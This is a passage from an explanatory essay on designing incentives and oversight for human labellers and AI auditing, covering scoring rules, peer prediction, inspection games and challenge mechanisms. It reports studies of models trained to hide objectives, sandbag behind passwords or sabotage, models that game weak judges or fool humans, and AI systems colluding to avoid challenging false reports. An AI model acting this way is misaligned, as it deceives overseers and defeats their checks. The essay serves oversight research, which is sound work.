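Developers often need labellers to report beliefs, such as how likely it is that a program works, rather than preferences. If someone later runs the program, the developer can pay the labeller according to how accurate her estimate was.

A proper scoring rule is a payment formula that gives a person the highest expected reward when she reports her true belief. In one popular version, the reward is a chance of winning a fixed prize, so the rule works even for people who dislike risk. If she reports a probability *q* for an event, her chance of winning is 1 − (1 − *q*)² if the event happens and 1 − *q*² if it doesn't. The table shows these chances for someone who thinks the event is 80 percent likely.

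| Report | Chance of winning if it happens | Chance of winning if it doesn't | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

An honest report gives the highest overall chance of winning the prize. A false report lowers that chance by the square of its distance from the true belief, so a small lie reduces it very little. With a prize of $8, someone who believes 80 percent but reports 70 percent loses 8 cents on average.

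Honesty isn't an obviously dominant strategy here either. An honest report might leave her with a 36 percent chance of winning, while reporting 50 percent guarantees her a 75 percent chance. To see why honesty is best, she has to weigh the two cases by how likely they are.

### Explaining the incentives

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people report more honestly when they understand this payment rule. Students at the University of Pittsburgh learned the chance that a computer would select a red urn instead of a blue one, such as 8 in 10, and then had to report that chance. The right answer was on the screen, so any other report was false. Each group had about 60 students, who did this ten times for a possible prize of $8.

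All the students earned money under the same rule, and the experimenters told all of them that an accurate report would give them the best chance of winning. The groups differed only in what else they learned about the rule.

| What students learned about the rule | False reports | False reports when the chance wasn't 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Exact chances of winning for each report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
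| Exact chances and a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| A description without numbers | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Nothing more | 21.7% | 20.3% |

The students who saw the exact chances without a calculator were the least honest. Only 15 percent of them gave the right answer every time, compared with 50 percent of the group that received no extra information. A fifth group saw its chances of winning only after each round, and its rate of false reports rose from 21.7 percent in the first two rounds to 34.2 percent in the last two.

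When students saw the exact chances on the screen, they tended to shift their reports towards 50 percent. The table of winning chances makes this tempting, because moving from 80 to 70 percent loses 5 points if the likely urn turns out to be the right one but gains 15 points if it doesn't. One student explained starting at 50 percent because that guaranteed a 75 percent chance of the prize. The calculator shows that this lowers the overall chance of winning, but it only partly solved the problem. Danz and colleagues attribute about a quarter of the false reports on uneven chances to difficulty in combining the two cases, and over a third to other features of the incentives. Some students may have understood the incentives but preferred to be protected in both cases, which would mean the incentives themselves were wrong.

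Danz and colleagues tested the payment rule separately from the act of reporting by offering another 162 people the same pairs of winning chances without asking for a belief. Each pair was a red and a blue lottery ticket, and a random draw decided which colour counted. Most people failed to choose the pair with the best overall chance of winning. When the red ticket had a 20 percent chance of counting, about half chose a pair whose two chances of winning were closer together than in the best pair.

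Biased reports can also lead researchers to the wrong conclusion. In a repeat of a well-known study of competition, when participants didn't see the exact incentives, men rated their chance of coming first 15 percentage points higher than women of similar ability did. When participants saw the exact incentives, the gap was 4 points and not statistically significant. The men were more confident to begin with, so their answers changed more when participants shaded their reports towards the middle. A developer who asks labellers how sure they are might likewise miss a real difference between two groups of labellers, or between two kinds of output.

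Other belief tasks show a similar pattern. In *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility*, Sun (2022) told participants the incentives of a different payment rule and also found more false reports, although people spent just as long on the task. In *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) review the experiments and conclude that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage honest reports.

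### When a mistake looks like a preference

In *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition of the BDM Method*, Cason and Plott report an experiment in which most subjects named the wrong price for a card worth $2. They attribute these errors to subjects misunderstanding the task, not to unusual preferences.

A subject might think, for instance, that she will receive the price she names, when she will actually receive the randomly drawn price. Suppose the drawn price is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $6. If she received the price she named, her best choice would be $4, which gives her a one in three chance of making $2 more than the card is worth. Under the real rule, asking for $4 only makes her miss profitable sales between $2 and $4.

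Someone who saw only her answer would conclude that the card was worth $4 to her. Cason and Plott knew this was wrong because they had set the value themselves, but a developer who collects ratings usually can't tell whether they reflect what the labellers prefer. If many labellers misread an instruction in the same way, the reward model will learn a preference that none of them has, and more ratings will only reinforce the error.

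### Paying without knowing the answer

A scoring rule works only if someone eventually learns the answer. For questions nobody can settle, economists and computer scientists have proposed peer prediction, which pays people according to how their reports compare with others'. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016) explain in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* that any proper scoring rule can be turned into a payment of this kind.

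Suppose two labellers each judge whether an answer is good or bad. The second has an 80 percent chance of thinking it is good if the first does, and a 30 percent chance if the first thinks it is bad. The developer therefore treats a report of "good" from the first labeller as a prediction that the second will say "good" with 80 percent probability, and a report of "bad" as a prediction of 30 percent. The scoring rule above then determines the first labeller's chance of winning a prize.

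If the second labeller is honest, the first should be too. When she thinks the answer is good, saying so gives her an 84 percent chance of winning, and saying "bad" gives her 59 percent. When she thinks it is bad, honesty gives her 79 percent and lying 54 percent. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium. But it is not a dominant strategy, and there are more profitable equilibria:

| What both labellers do | Average chance of winning |
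|---|---|
| Report honestly | 82% |
| Always say "good" | 96% |
| Always say "bad" | 91% |

Kong and colleagues note that the equilibrium in which everyone reports honestly typically doesn't pay the most, and that people may earn more by all giving the same report regardless of what they think.

People do find these equilibria. In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) ran the first controlled online experiment on peer prediction, in which groups of participants played a repeated game in real time. The payments gave participants a reason to stop telling the truth, and many learned to coordinate on uninformative reports. Without peer prediction, most players were consistently honest.

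Later designs make this harder by giving each person several items and paying labellers for agreeing with each other more often on the same item than on different ones. In the example, honest labellers agree 76 percent of the time on the same answer and 52 percent of the time on different answers, a difference of 24 points. Labellers who always say "good" agree every time in both cases, so the difference is zero. But labellers could still coordinate on something easy to see, such as length. If half of the answers are long and everyone calls only those good, they agree every time on the same answer and half the time on different ones, a difference of 50 points and about twice what they would earn by reading carefully.

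Peer prediction also handles systematic errors badly. A labeller who spots a flaw that most people miss should expect the others to call the answer good, and she may earn more by agreeing with them. The method would then discourage the reports a developer most needs.

### Flat pay or incentives

These results are a good reason to pay labellers a flat fee and simply ask them to be honest. A flat fee gives them nothing to misunderstand or hedge against, and no reason to coordinate. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, honesty was common without any special payment.

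In the experiment by Danz and colleagues, the students who knew least about their incentives did best, but this doesn't support flat pay. Those students still earned money under the scoring rule and knew that accuracy would help them win. The experiment compared ways of explaining an incentive and didn't test what happens without one. Danz and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which people reported beliefs more accurately when paid for accuracy.

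Honesty also took almost no effort in these experiments, since the students only had to copy a number from the screen. In a harder part of the experiment, they had to update their beliefs after seeing balls drawn from the urn. About 33 percent of reports were far from the correct answer in the group that saw exact incentives, compared with 25 to 28 percent in most of the other groups, so seeing the incentives still seemed to make reports less accurate. Even this task was far easier than checking a long program. Labellers and debate judges who are paid a flat fee earn the same even if they skim the program or skip the arguments.

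The best option for difficult tasks is probably to pay for accuracy where the developer can check it, and to explain the payment in a sentence or two. Labellers don't seem to need the formula. The students who saw no numbers could ask for the details at the end of the experiment, and only one of 60 did. But the developer has to make sure that honesty really is the best strategy, since labellers would be relying on her word.

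The developer can also just ask which of two events is more likely and pay a prize for the right answer, as Danz and colleagues suggest. Someone who is 80 percent sure would lower their chance of winning from 80 to 20 percent by naming the event they think is less likely, so the incentive to answer truthfully is easy to see. The developer no longer learns how sure the person is, but a rough answer may be more useful than a precise one that has been distorted.

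None of this would stop Maya from lying about politeness, because she gains from how the system behaves and not from her fee. The developer could hire labellers who don't care about the result, but they may not share the values of the people who will use the system. If the developer wants reports from people with a stake in the result, she has to combine them in a way that doesn't reward exaggeration, and accept some loss of quality.

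## Auditing games and challenges to a false report

A developer who can't remove the reason to lie can still make lying risky by checking some of the reports herself or letting someone else who knows the truth dispute them.

In AI safety, "auditing game" usually means an exercise in which one team plants a fault in a model and another team looks for it. These exercises measure how well auditors find a fault when they look. The term can also mean the inspection game, a simpler situation that economists study, in which one party decides whether to break a rule and another decides whether to check. The basic inspection game assumes that a check always detects a violation, and is about how often to check.

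### Searching a model for a planted fault

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The model exploited flaws in reward models and concealed that it was doing so (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025, *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). Its training documents described 52 supposed flaws, such as a preference for answers that recommend films. Three teams had the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and samples of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, and failed despite extensive efforts, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*. Only one team had such limited access, so its failure might be due to the team as well as the access.

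The success of auditors who can only exchange text with a model also depends on how well the model has learned to keep its secret. Asking the original model to write the user's next message revealed something about the flaws in 1.2 percent of samples, and asking it to continue a text about "the assistant" did so in 11.4 percent. Both prompts almost always failed on a replica that Sheshadri and colleagues had trained to resist questioning.

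None of these teams could accuse an innocent model, because the only model was guilty. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a UK AI Security Institute exercise on sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in which false accusations were possible. A team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which imitated a weaker model unless the prompt contained a hidden password. The password for one of them, Oak, was a list of tools indented by two spaces instead of the usual four. The other three models were benign, but two had distracting habits such as overusing double negatives.

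The auditors, also a team of three or four, first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, question the models and examine their internal activity. They then had another 80 hours and permission to train the models. The table shows how likely they thought it was that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | Truth | Before training access | After training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tests | 25% | 96% |
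| Oak | Sandbags on one test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

At first the auditors were right only about Oak, and they named Cedar as the only model fit to deploy. Training then exposed Cedar, because a single correct demonstration made it show its full ability. But the auditors also became less suspicious of Oak, so they finished with two right answers out of five, slightly below the average of two and a half they would have got by tossing a coin.

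Some errors came from how the auditors spent their time. They never trained Yew, and they never trained any model on the one task where Oak sandbagged. Taylor and colleagues later found that this training would probably have exposed Oak's sandbagging and reduced suspicion of Yew. Other errors would have been harder to avoid, because training sometimes improved benign models too. The study had only one team of auditors and a handful of models, so it can't show how often such audits fail.

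Anthropic's blind audit of five models, described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), went much better. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts for each audit. A researcher who does the same job in the company's real audits then had two hours to judge the models. He put the probability of being a saboteur above 97 percent for each of the three saboteurs and below 50 percent for each of the two benign models.

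On its own, the agent identified only one saboteur. It usually flagged the incriminating transcripts of the other two, but its summaries left them out, and its average scores did not make them stand out from many milder oddities. The researcher found these two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. His task was also easier than that of Taylor and colleagues' auditors, because nobody had trained these saboteurs to hide, and one wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic.

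Fully automated audits allow many more trials. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery and secret loyalty to a country, in 56 models and had an AI agent investigate each model. The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5 percent of attempts when it used ordinary conversation. With its best tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for the audited model to continue, it succeeded in 58 percent. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an earlier agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

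More evidence didn't always help. When the AuditBench agent also received transcripts from a fairly narrow set of automated tests, mostly about opportunities for serious sabotage, its overall success fell to 30.9 percent. It identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 attempts, up from 17, but identified a planted attitude to animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. Because the agent could submit ten guesses about each model and every model had something to find, the results don't measure false accusations, the mistake that Taylor and colleagues' auditors made most often.

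In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) similarly found that human auditors could barely tell sabotaged research projects from honest ones.

### How often to check

In all these exercises, someone planted the fault before the audit began, so the prospect of an audit couldn't deter it. The inspection game includes deterrence. Suppose a contractor runs safety tests for an AI company and could save work by inventing the results. He gains 2 if nobody notices and loses 6 if the company's auditor catches him. The auditor loses 1 when she checks and 10 when she misses a violation.

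| | Contractor is honest | Contractor cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor checks | Auditor −1, contractor 0 | Auditor −1, contractor −6 |
| Auditor doesn't check | Auditor 0, contractor 0 | Auditor −10, contractor +2 |

The auditor should check if the contractor cheats but not otherwise, and the contractor should cheat only if she won't check. Neither has a dominant strategy, so neither can have an obviously dominant one, and no explanation of the rules could make the best move obvious.

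In the only equilibrium, both choose at random. If the auditor checks with probability *p*, cheating earns the contractor 2(1 − *p*) − 6*p* on average, which is zero when *p* is 25 percent. If the contractor cheats with probability *q*, not checking costs the auditor 10*q* on average, which equals the cost of a check when *q* is 10 percent.

How often the auditor checks depends on the contractor's payoffs, and how often the contractor cheats depends on the auditor's. If the company doubles the penalty to 12, the auditor needs to check only 2 times in 14, or about 14 percent. The contractor still cheats 10 percent of the time, because the auditor's payoffs haven't changed. If the penalty stays the same but the auditor's loss from a missed violation is 20, cheating falls to 5 percent and she still checks 25 percent of the time. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*,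 calls this the strategic incentive effect.

Correct play requires the auditor to check 25 percent of the time, but she has no incentive to keep to that rate. When the contractor cheats 10 percent of the time, she gets the same expected payoff whether or not she checks, so every checking rate serves her equally well.

### Inspection games in the laboratory

In *Discretionary Sanctions and Rewards in the Repeated Inspection Game*, Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2015) paired 178 people as employers and employees for at least 70 rounds. In each round the employee worked or shirked while the employer decided whether to inspect. In the single-round equilibrium for these payoffs, the employer inspects with 75 percent probability and the employee shirks with the same probability. In the basic version, employers inspected 70 percent of the time, but employees shirked only 46 percent of the time.

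Given how often employees shirked, a round was worth an average of 20.8 points to the employer with an inspection and 26.6 without one. Employers therefore seem to have inspected too much, although this may have been reasonable because an employer who stopped inspecting might have faced more shirking from the same employee later. Repeated play also has other equilibria, including some in which the employee shirks only occasionally.

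The prediction about penalties also fails in part. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009) reports an experiment with 196 people in which a higher penalty led to fewer inspections, as the equilibrium predicts, but also to fewer violations. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) attributes the drop in violations to people's limited strategic reasoning. For example, if the penalty for the contractor doubles and the auditor cuts her checks only from 25 to 20 percent, he loses 0.8 on average by cheating, so he does better to stop. A fully strategic auditor would have cut her checks further.

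In other versions of the Nottingham experiment, employers could spend their own points to punish or reward employees after each round. A purely selfish employer would do neither.

| What the employer could do | Inspections | Shirking |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect only | 70% | 46% |
| Punish after an inspection | 56% | 29% |
| Reward after an inspection | 76% | 29% |
| Punish after any round | 55% | 29% |
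| Reward after any round | 32% | 15% |

Allowing employers to give rewards after any round worked best, but they could reward the right people only because they could tell from the payoffs who had worked, even without an inspection. An auditor who skips a report usually doesn't learn whether it was honest. She is more like the employers who could reward or punish only after inspecting. Those employers reduced shirking to 29 percent, whether they used rewards or punishments.

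In theory, bonuses can even increase cheating. If the auditor has to pay 1 to a contractor she finds honest, checking costs her more, so cheating must be more common before a check is worthwhile. In the example, the equilibrium rate of cheating rises from 10 to 18 percent. Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014), in *Encouraging Compliance*, tested a game in which standard theory predicts that bonuses encourage violations and fines deter them, and found that fines did deter violations.

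The equilibrium also requires people to choose unpredictably, which average rates don't show. An auditor who checks every fourth report has the right average, but the contractor can safely cheat on the other three. An auditor who only avoids checking twice in a row can also check 25 percent of reports overall, but a contractor who notices can cheat right after each check and gain 2 every time. *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (Walker and Wooders, 2001) found that even leading tennis players switched the direction of their serves too often for the sequence to be random.

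### Committing to a random draw

The company can take the decision away from the auditor. Suppose it announces that a computer will select each report with a probability of 26 percent, and that the auditor must check every report selected. The contractor now loses 0.08 on average by cheating, so he does better to be honest. The auditor only has to carry out the checks, without predicting what he will do or inventing a random sequence.

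The draw also saves the company money. In the equilibrium without commitment, each report costs the auditor an average of 1 in checks or missed violations. With the draw, there are no violations, and the checks cost an average of 0.26 per report. A higher penalty also becomes useful. If the penalty is 12, selecting 15 percent of reports is enough to deter cheating, and the average cost falls to 0.15.

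The commitment is hard to keep because, once the contractor is honest, every check finds nothing and looks like a waste of time. If the auditor skips half of the selected reports, the real checking rate is 13 percent, and cheating earns the contractor 0.96 on average. The company therefore needs evidence that she made each check, such as a record that someone else can inspect.

A rate of 26 percent also leaves almost no margin for misjudgment. A contractor who thinks the rate is 20 percent expects to gain 0.4 by cheating. At a true rate of 40 percent, a contractor who cheats loses 1.2 on average, and the checks cost 0.4 per report, still much less than 1. If a check finds only half of all violations, the rate has to be above 50 percent to deter cheating. If it finds fewer than a quarter, even checking every report is not enough.

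Li's definition suggests another reason for a margin, though this application of it is an inference. Once the company has committed to the draw, honesty is the contractor's best strategy on average. But it is not obviously dominant, because cheating can gain him 2 and honesty always gives him 0. Honesty would be obviously dominant only if a check were certain. A contractor who hopes to be lucky may still cheat under a random draw that should deter him.

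The auditor can also choose at random where to check. If the contractor could hide a problem in any of ten places and the auditor has time to check three, choosing three at random gives each place a 30 percent chance of a check, which is enough to deter him. If the auditor always checked the same three, the contractor could safely cheat in the other seven once he knew the list. Places where he would gain more by cheating need more frequent checks. If he would gain 6 instead of 2, the chance of a check needed to deter him rises from 25 to 50 percent.

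The case for a random draw is weaker in audits of models. Random checks deter a contractor, or an AI system that weighs the risk of being caught, but they don't prevent a fault that training left behind by accident. They can also take time away from good leads. The researcher in the audit by Treutlein and colleagues succeeded by reading the most suspicious transcripts, not a random sample. An auditor should probably spend most of her time following leads and the rest on random checks, so that nobody can learn which places she never examines.

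### Letting the other party dispute a report

If the person in charge can't recognise the truth even after looking, she can't check a report herself, but she may still be able to use two other people who both know the truth. Moore and Repullo (1988), in *Subgame Perfect Implementation*, showed how letting one of them challenge the other's report can make honesty the equilibrium in a very wide range of such situations.

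Suppose a buyer has ordered custom software. Once it is finished, he and the seller both know whether it is worth $100 or $40 to him, but no court could tell. They want the price to be half of the value, and the software is worth nothing to the seller if he doesn't buy it. The contract could work as follows:

1. The buyer reports the value. If he says $100, he pays $50 and the procedure ends.
2. If he says $40, the seller can accept a price of $20 or challenge him.
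3. If she challenges, he pays a fine of $60 and may buy the software for $70.
4. If he buys, the seller receives the $70 and his fine, because his choice suggests that he lied. If he refuses, there is no sale and she also pays a fine of $60.

The argument for honesty works backward from the buyer's final decision. Suppose the software is worth $100 and the buyer has lied. After a challenge, buying leaves him $30 worse off overall and refusing leaves him $60 worse off, so he buys. The seller expects this and challenges, because she will receive $130 instead of $20. The buyer expects the challenge, so he tells the truth at the start and gains $50. If the software is worth $40, he would refuse to pay $70, so the seller doesn't challenge an honest report.

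This is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that every planned move would still be best if a player had to make it. In equilibrium, nobody challenges or pays a fine. But honesty isn't a dominant strategy for the buyer, who would gain $80 by lying to a seller who never challenged. By Li's test, if both care only about money, a buyer caught lying has an obviously dominant choice in step 4, but the seller's challenge is not obviously dominant because it might cost her $60, while accepting the low price guarantees her $20.

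### Why people don't challenge

In experiments, even the last step was unreliable. Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021), in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, found that the large fines led people to retaliate against legitimate challenges. In the software example, a buyer caught lying has already lost $60. If he is angry, he may be willing to lose another $30 by refusing to buy, because this turns the seller's gain of $130 into a loss of $60.

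The rest of the argument then fails too. The seller should challenge a lie only if she thinks the chance that the buyer will buy is above 42 percent. The buyer gains on average by lying if he thinks she will challenge less than 27 percent of the time. A better explanation of the rules wouldn't solve this problem, because the buyer who retaliates understands them but wants something the designer didn't account for.

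Removing the seller's fine when the buyer refuses can help, because she should then challenge a lie if she thinks there is even a 15 percent chance that he will buy. But she could also challenge an honest buyer, which would cost her just $20 and him $80. Fehr and colleagues added the wish to retaliate to their theory and used the theory to design a more robust mechanism, which achieved high rates of honesty in their experiments.

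People also doubt that others will play correctly. Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2018), in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, found that many buyers lied because they expected sellers to behave in ways that made lying more profitable. Lies became more common when the parties were slightly uncertain about the value.

In theory, too, a little uncertainty prevents complete honesty from being an equilibrium. Suppose the seller misjudges the software's value 5 percent of the time and the buyer never does. If buyers were always honest, a seller who thought the software was worth $100 but heard the buyer report $40 should conclude that she had made a mistake. She wouldn't challenge the report, so the buyer could safely lie.

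In *Getting Dynamic Implementation to Work*, Chen, Holden and colleagues (2023) tested a simpler design in which both parties report at the same time. A second stage follows only if their reports differ. In a version with the numbers above, the buyer pays the $60 fine in this stage and decides whether to buy for $70. The seller receives the fine if her report fits his decision and pays $60 if it doesn't. The table shows what she earns if he bases that decision on the true value.

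| True value | Buyer's report | Seller reports the truth | Seller reports the other value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $100 | $50 | $10 |
| $100 | $40 | $130 | $20 |
| $40 | $40 | $20 | −$60 |
| $40 | $100 | $60 | $50 |

The seller does better by telling the truth, whatever the buyer reports. Knowing this, the buyer should be honest too. The seller no longer has to decide whether to accuse someone, or to predict what a person who has just made a foolish report will do next. Because she doesn't hear his report first, she can't defer to it when she is unsure.

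The buyer could still refuse out of spite, so the design depends on his second decision as much as the original does. But Chen and colleagues found that it worked well in the laboratory, both with and without uncertainty about the value. It also led the two parties to invest efficiently before the sale.

### When the disputing parties are AI systems

Debate resembles a challenge mechanism, since Alice makes a claim and Bob can dispute it. But in doubly-efficient debate, a human checks the disputed step, so Alice has no final choice with which to punish Bob. Bob also has less to lose by challenging than the software seller does. He loses the debate if he disputes nothing, whereas the seller can accept $20 and avoid the risk of a fine. Bob should therefore challenge even when he thinks Alice probably knows better. However, this means a human has to settle a dispute every time, which a challenge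 mechanism is designed to avoid.

Some developers may still want a challenge mechanism for questions that two AI systems can answer but no human can check. Spite might matter less between AI systems, because a system rewarded in training only for its own payoff should learn not to refuse an offer at its own expense. But language models learn from human writing and might imitate human retaliation, and the experiments above tested only people.

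An AI system could also have a strategic reason to refuse. Suppose the buyer in the software example can prove in advance that he will refuse after any challenge. The seller then does best to accept $20, and the buyer keeps $80 without having to refuse. UK AISI notes that AI systems may be better than people at making such commitments, for instance by sharing some of their code. Two systems could also agree not to challenge each other's false reports. They would have little reason to do this in a debate, where one side's win is the other's loss, but under a challenge mechanism both can gain from it. The institute's agenda includes open questions about how to prevent such collusion and how independent two systems need to be.

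If training makes the reporting system nearly always honest, the other system gets almost no practice at challenging lies, and the reporting system is rarely caught and penalized. Developers could keep both in practice by deliberately inserting false reports, as teams in auditing exercises plant faults. They could do this only on questions whose answers they already know.

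## Redesigning the human's task

Dana needed a new payment rule, a clearer auction, a confirmation screen or a mechanic's help, depending on why she bid the wrong amount for the bicycle. Each change to an oversight protocol likewise reduces some departures from correct play but does little about the others, and each has a drawback.

### One small question at a time

A designer can show each judge a single step of an argument instead of all of it. This mainly addresses failures of recognition, because the judge no longer has to work out how everything she has read should affect one verdict.

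The research organisation Ought (2020) split the work of judging claims about film reviews among several people. An expert read a review and wrote a claim that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert supported it with smaller claims, and supported those with quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined each step. Each judge saw one step and said how likely it was to hold. Software combined the answers of at least four judges per step, and accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

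People who saw only the main claims did no better than chance. When judges assessed arguments of about four steps each, the method accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones, for an accuracy of 69 percent. But Ought chose the settings for combining the judges' answers after seeing the data, and two other settings gave accuracies of 59 and 55 percent. Judges disagreed so widely about single steps that the result depended on whether the software used the most sceptical answer or one nearer the middle.

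Showing one step at a time also hid some flaws. One false claim was that a film features high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "kids" and "brats", by which the reviewer meant immature adults. The rest of the review made this clear, but no short quotation did, and the second expert could reply only with quotations. Ought examined nine false claims that had passed at one of the settings, and in eight of them, judges had failed to notice that part of a claim had no evidence.

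Ought suggested letting the second expert explain an objection in words and making the steps simpler. But simpler steps mean more steps, and mistakes add up across them, as they did for the subjects who divided 20 units one at a time.

### Leaving the strategy to software

The designer can also take over the judge's strategic choices. In an audit, software can draw the cases to check. In the debate about primes, software would apply the rule that a debater caught in a false statement loses, and the judge would say only whether 777 is prime. She then can't misapply the rule, which completely removes one kind of recognition failure, but she is no better at telling whether 777 is prime.

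The designer still has to choose the rule, and in Ought's experiment that choice changed accuracy by 14 percentage points even though the judges' responses stayed the same. But the designer can test a rule on claims with known answers and correct it once for everyone.

A judge who only answers whether the last statement is true loses her discretion. If both debaters have misread the question, for example, she has no way to report it. The designer could add a button that refers the debate to someone with more time, but a debater who is about to lose would then try to get the judge to press it.

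### Practice and comprehension tests

Practice with feedback can reduce failures of recognition and correct systematic errors if the practice questions expose them. Most of the evidence comes from simple games, where feedback increased correct play more than obvious strategy-proofness did. A debate judge needs practice debates with known answers, and these may be easier than the debates that matter.

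A comprehension test is easier to run but shows less, because people who can explain why honesty is safe don't always act honestly. It is most useful for excluding people who don't understand the task at all.

UK AISI notes that people who audit an AI system's work may find it hard to stay alert for rare failures when nearly every action they review is fine. Planting known faults gives auditors something to find and measures how many they miss. If one item in ten is planted, they spend about a tenth of their time on work that needed no review, and they may come to expect more faults than there really are.

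### Critiques from an AI system

A critique points out a flaw that the judge might overlook, so it addresses systematic error. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to find as many faults as they could in short summaries. Those who also saw eight criticisms written by a language model found about 50 percent more faults.

People who see more criticisms might accept more bad ones. To check this, Saunders and colleagues asked the writers of some summaries to include a hidden flaw. Assisted readers found it 45 percent of the time, and unassisted readers 27 percent. The writers considered 71 percent of the assisted readers' criticisms valid, and 73 percent of the unassisted readers', so the extra criticisms were about as good as the rest. The help added little time. One limitation was that even the largest models seemed to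 detect some flaws that they couldn't or didn't put into words.

Later experiments with other kinds of help were less encouraging. Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers difficult questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, along with GPT-4's answers. Everyone could research the answers online, and half also received questions, written by the same model, to help them check its claims. This guidance gave no overall advantage. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. In a preliminary experiment, people who could talk to a model were right 69 percent of the time, less often than the model alone, which was right 75 percent of the time.

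The difference may be in what people had to check. A reader can check a criticism such as "the summary leaves out that the story takes place in a video game" against the text in front of her, but someone with no legal training has much more trouble checking a point about the law of evidence. Zhang and colleagues cite a fact-checking study in which explanations from a language model made people faster but led them to accept wrong but convincing answers. They also cite evidence that cognitive forcing, such as making a person commit to an answer before seeing the AI system's, reduces overreliance more than explanations do, though it takes more of the person's time.

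Critiques have since become part of training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model answers, a critic attacks the answer, and a weaker model judges. When developers trained the first model on the judge's approval alone, it quickly learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. With the critic, the judge stayed reliable throughout training. An even weaker judge was easier to exploit, but an extra round of debate offset this. The judge was a language model, so the result may not hold for human judges.

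A related proposal is to add an AI system that takes no side and warns the judge when a statement is likely to exploit a cognitive bias. No published experiment seems to have tested it. If 5 percent of statements were manipulative, and the system flagged 80 percent of those and 10 percent of the others, only about 30 percent of its warnings would be justified. The judge can't tell who is right even from a justified warning, since a debater can use manipulative rhetoric to support the truth. In the detective debates, judges who could name the side that used rhetoric were no better at finding the culprit.

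### Answers that people can check

Developers can also train a model to write answers that are easier to check, which should reduce both slips and systematic errors. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, found that a model trained only to get school mathematics problems right wrote solutions that people struggled to assess in limited time. They then trained the model in rounds, together with a smaller model called the verifier:

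1. The verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct, using solutions from earlier rounds.
2. In a "helpful" role, the larger model earns a reward for correct solutions, and a higher one if they convince the verifier.
3. In a "sneaky" role, the same model earns its reward for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.

As training went on, people became more accurate at judging the helpful solutions, even though the model had trained only against the small verifier. They became less accurate at judging the sneaky ones. The training therefore helps people judge solutions from a helpful model, but it can also produce a model that fools them more often.

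The other cost is that the helpful model solved fewer problems than one trained only for correctness, which Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. The method also needs problems with known answers, which are scarce in the subjects where people most need help.

Training a model only for a judge's approval can make it less accurate. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, rewarded small models for school mathematics solutions that a fixed judge model accepted. In one pairing, the share of answers to new problems that the judge accepted rose from 57 to 91 percent during training, while the share that were correct fell from 33 to 25 percent. One accepted solution was correct until the last step, where it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

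Kirchner and colleagues avoided this outcome in two ways that Wang's setup lacked. They never rewarded the helpful role for a wrong answer, but a developer can't guarantee that when nobody knows the answers. They also kept retraining the verifier on solutions meant to fool it. The human equivalent is to keep giving judges practice on the newest deceptive arguments.

### Several judges

Suppose five judges are each right 70 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if at least three of them are, which has a probability of

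10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84.

This works well for random slips but much less well for systematic errors. In the middle column of the table, a misconception makes every judge wrong on 20 percent of questions. On the other questions, their mistakes are independent and each judge is right 87.5 percent of the time, so a single judge is still right 70 percent overall. In the last column, all judges make exactly the same mistakes.

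| Number of judges | Independent mistakes | One shared misconception | Identical mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 77% | 70% |
| 5 | 84% | 79% | 70% |
| 11 | 92% | 80% | 70% |

When judges share the misconception, they cannot be right more than 80 percent of the time, however many of them vote. Voting lowers accuracy when most judges are wrong, as they were about *The Missing Briefcase*. If each of five judges had a 29 percent chance of picking the culprit, the majority would be right only 15 percent of the time.

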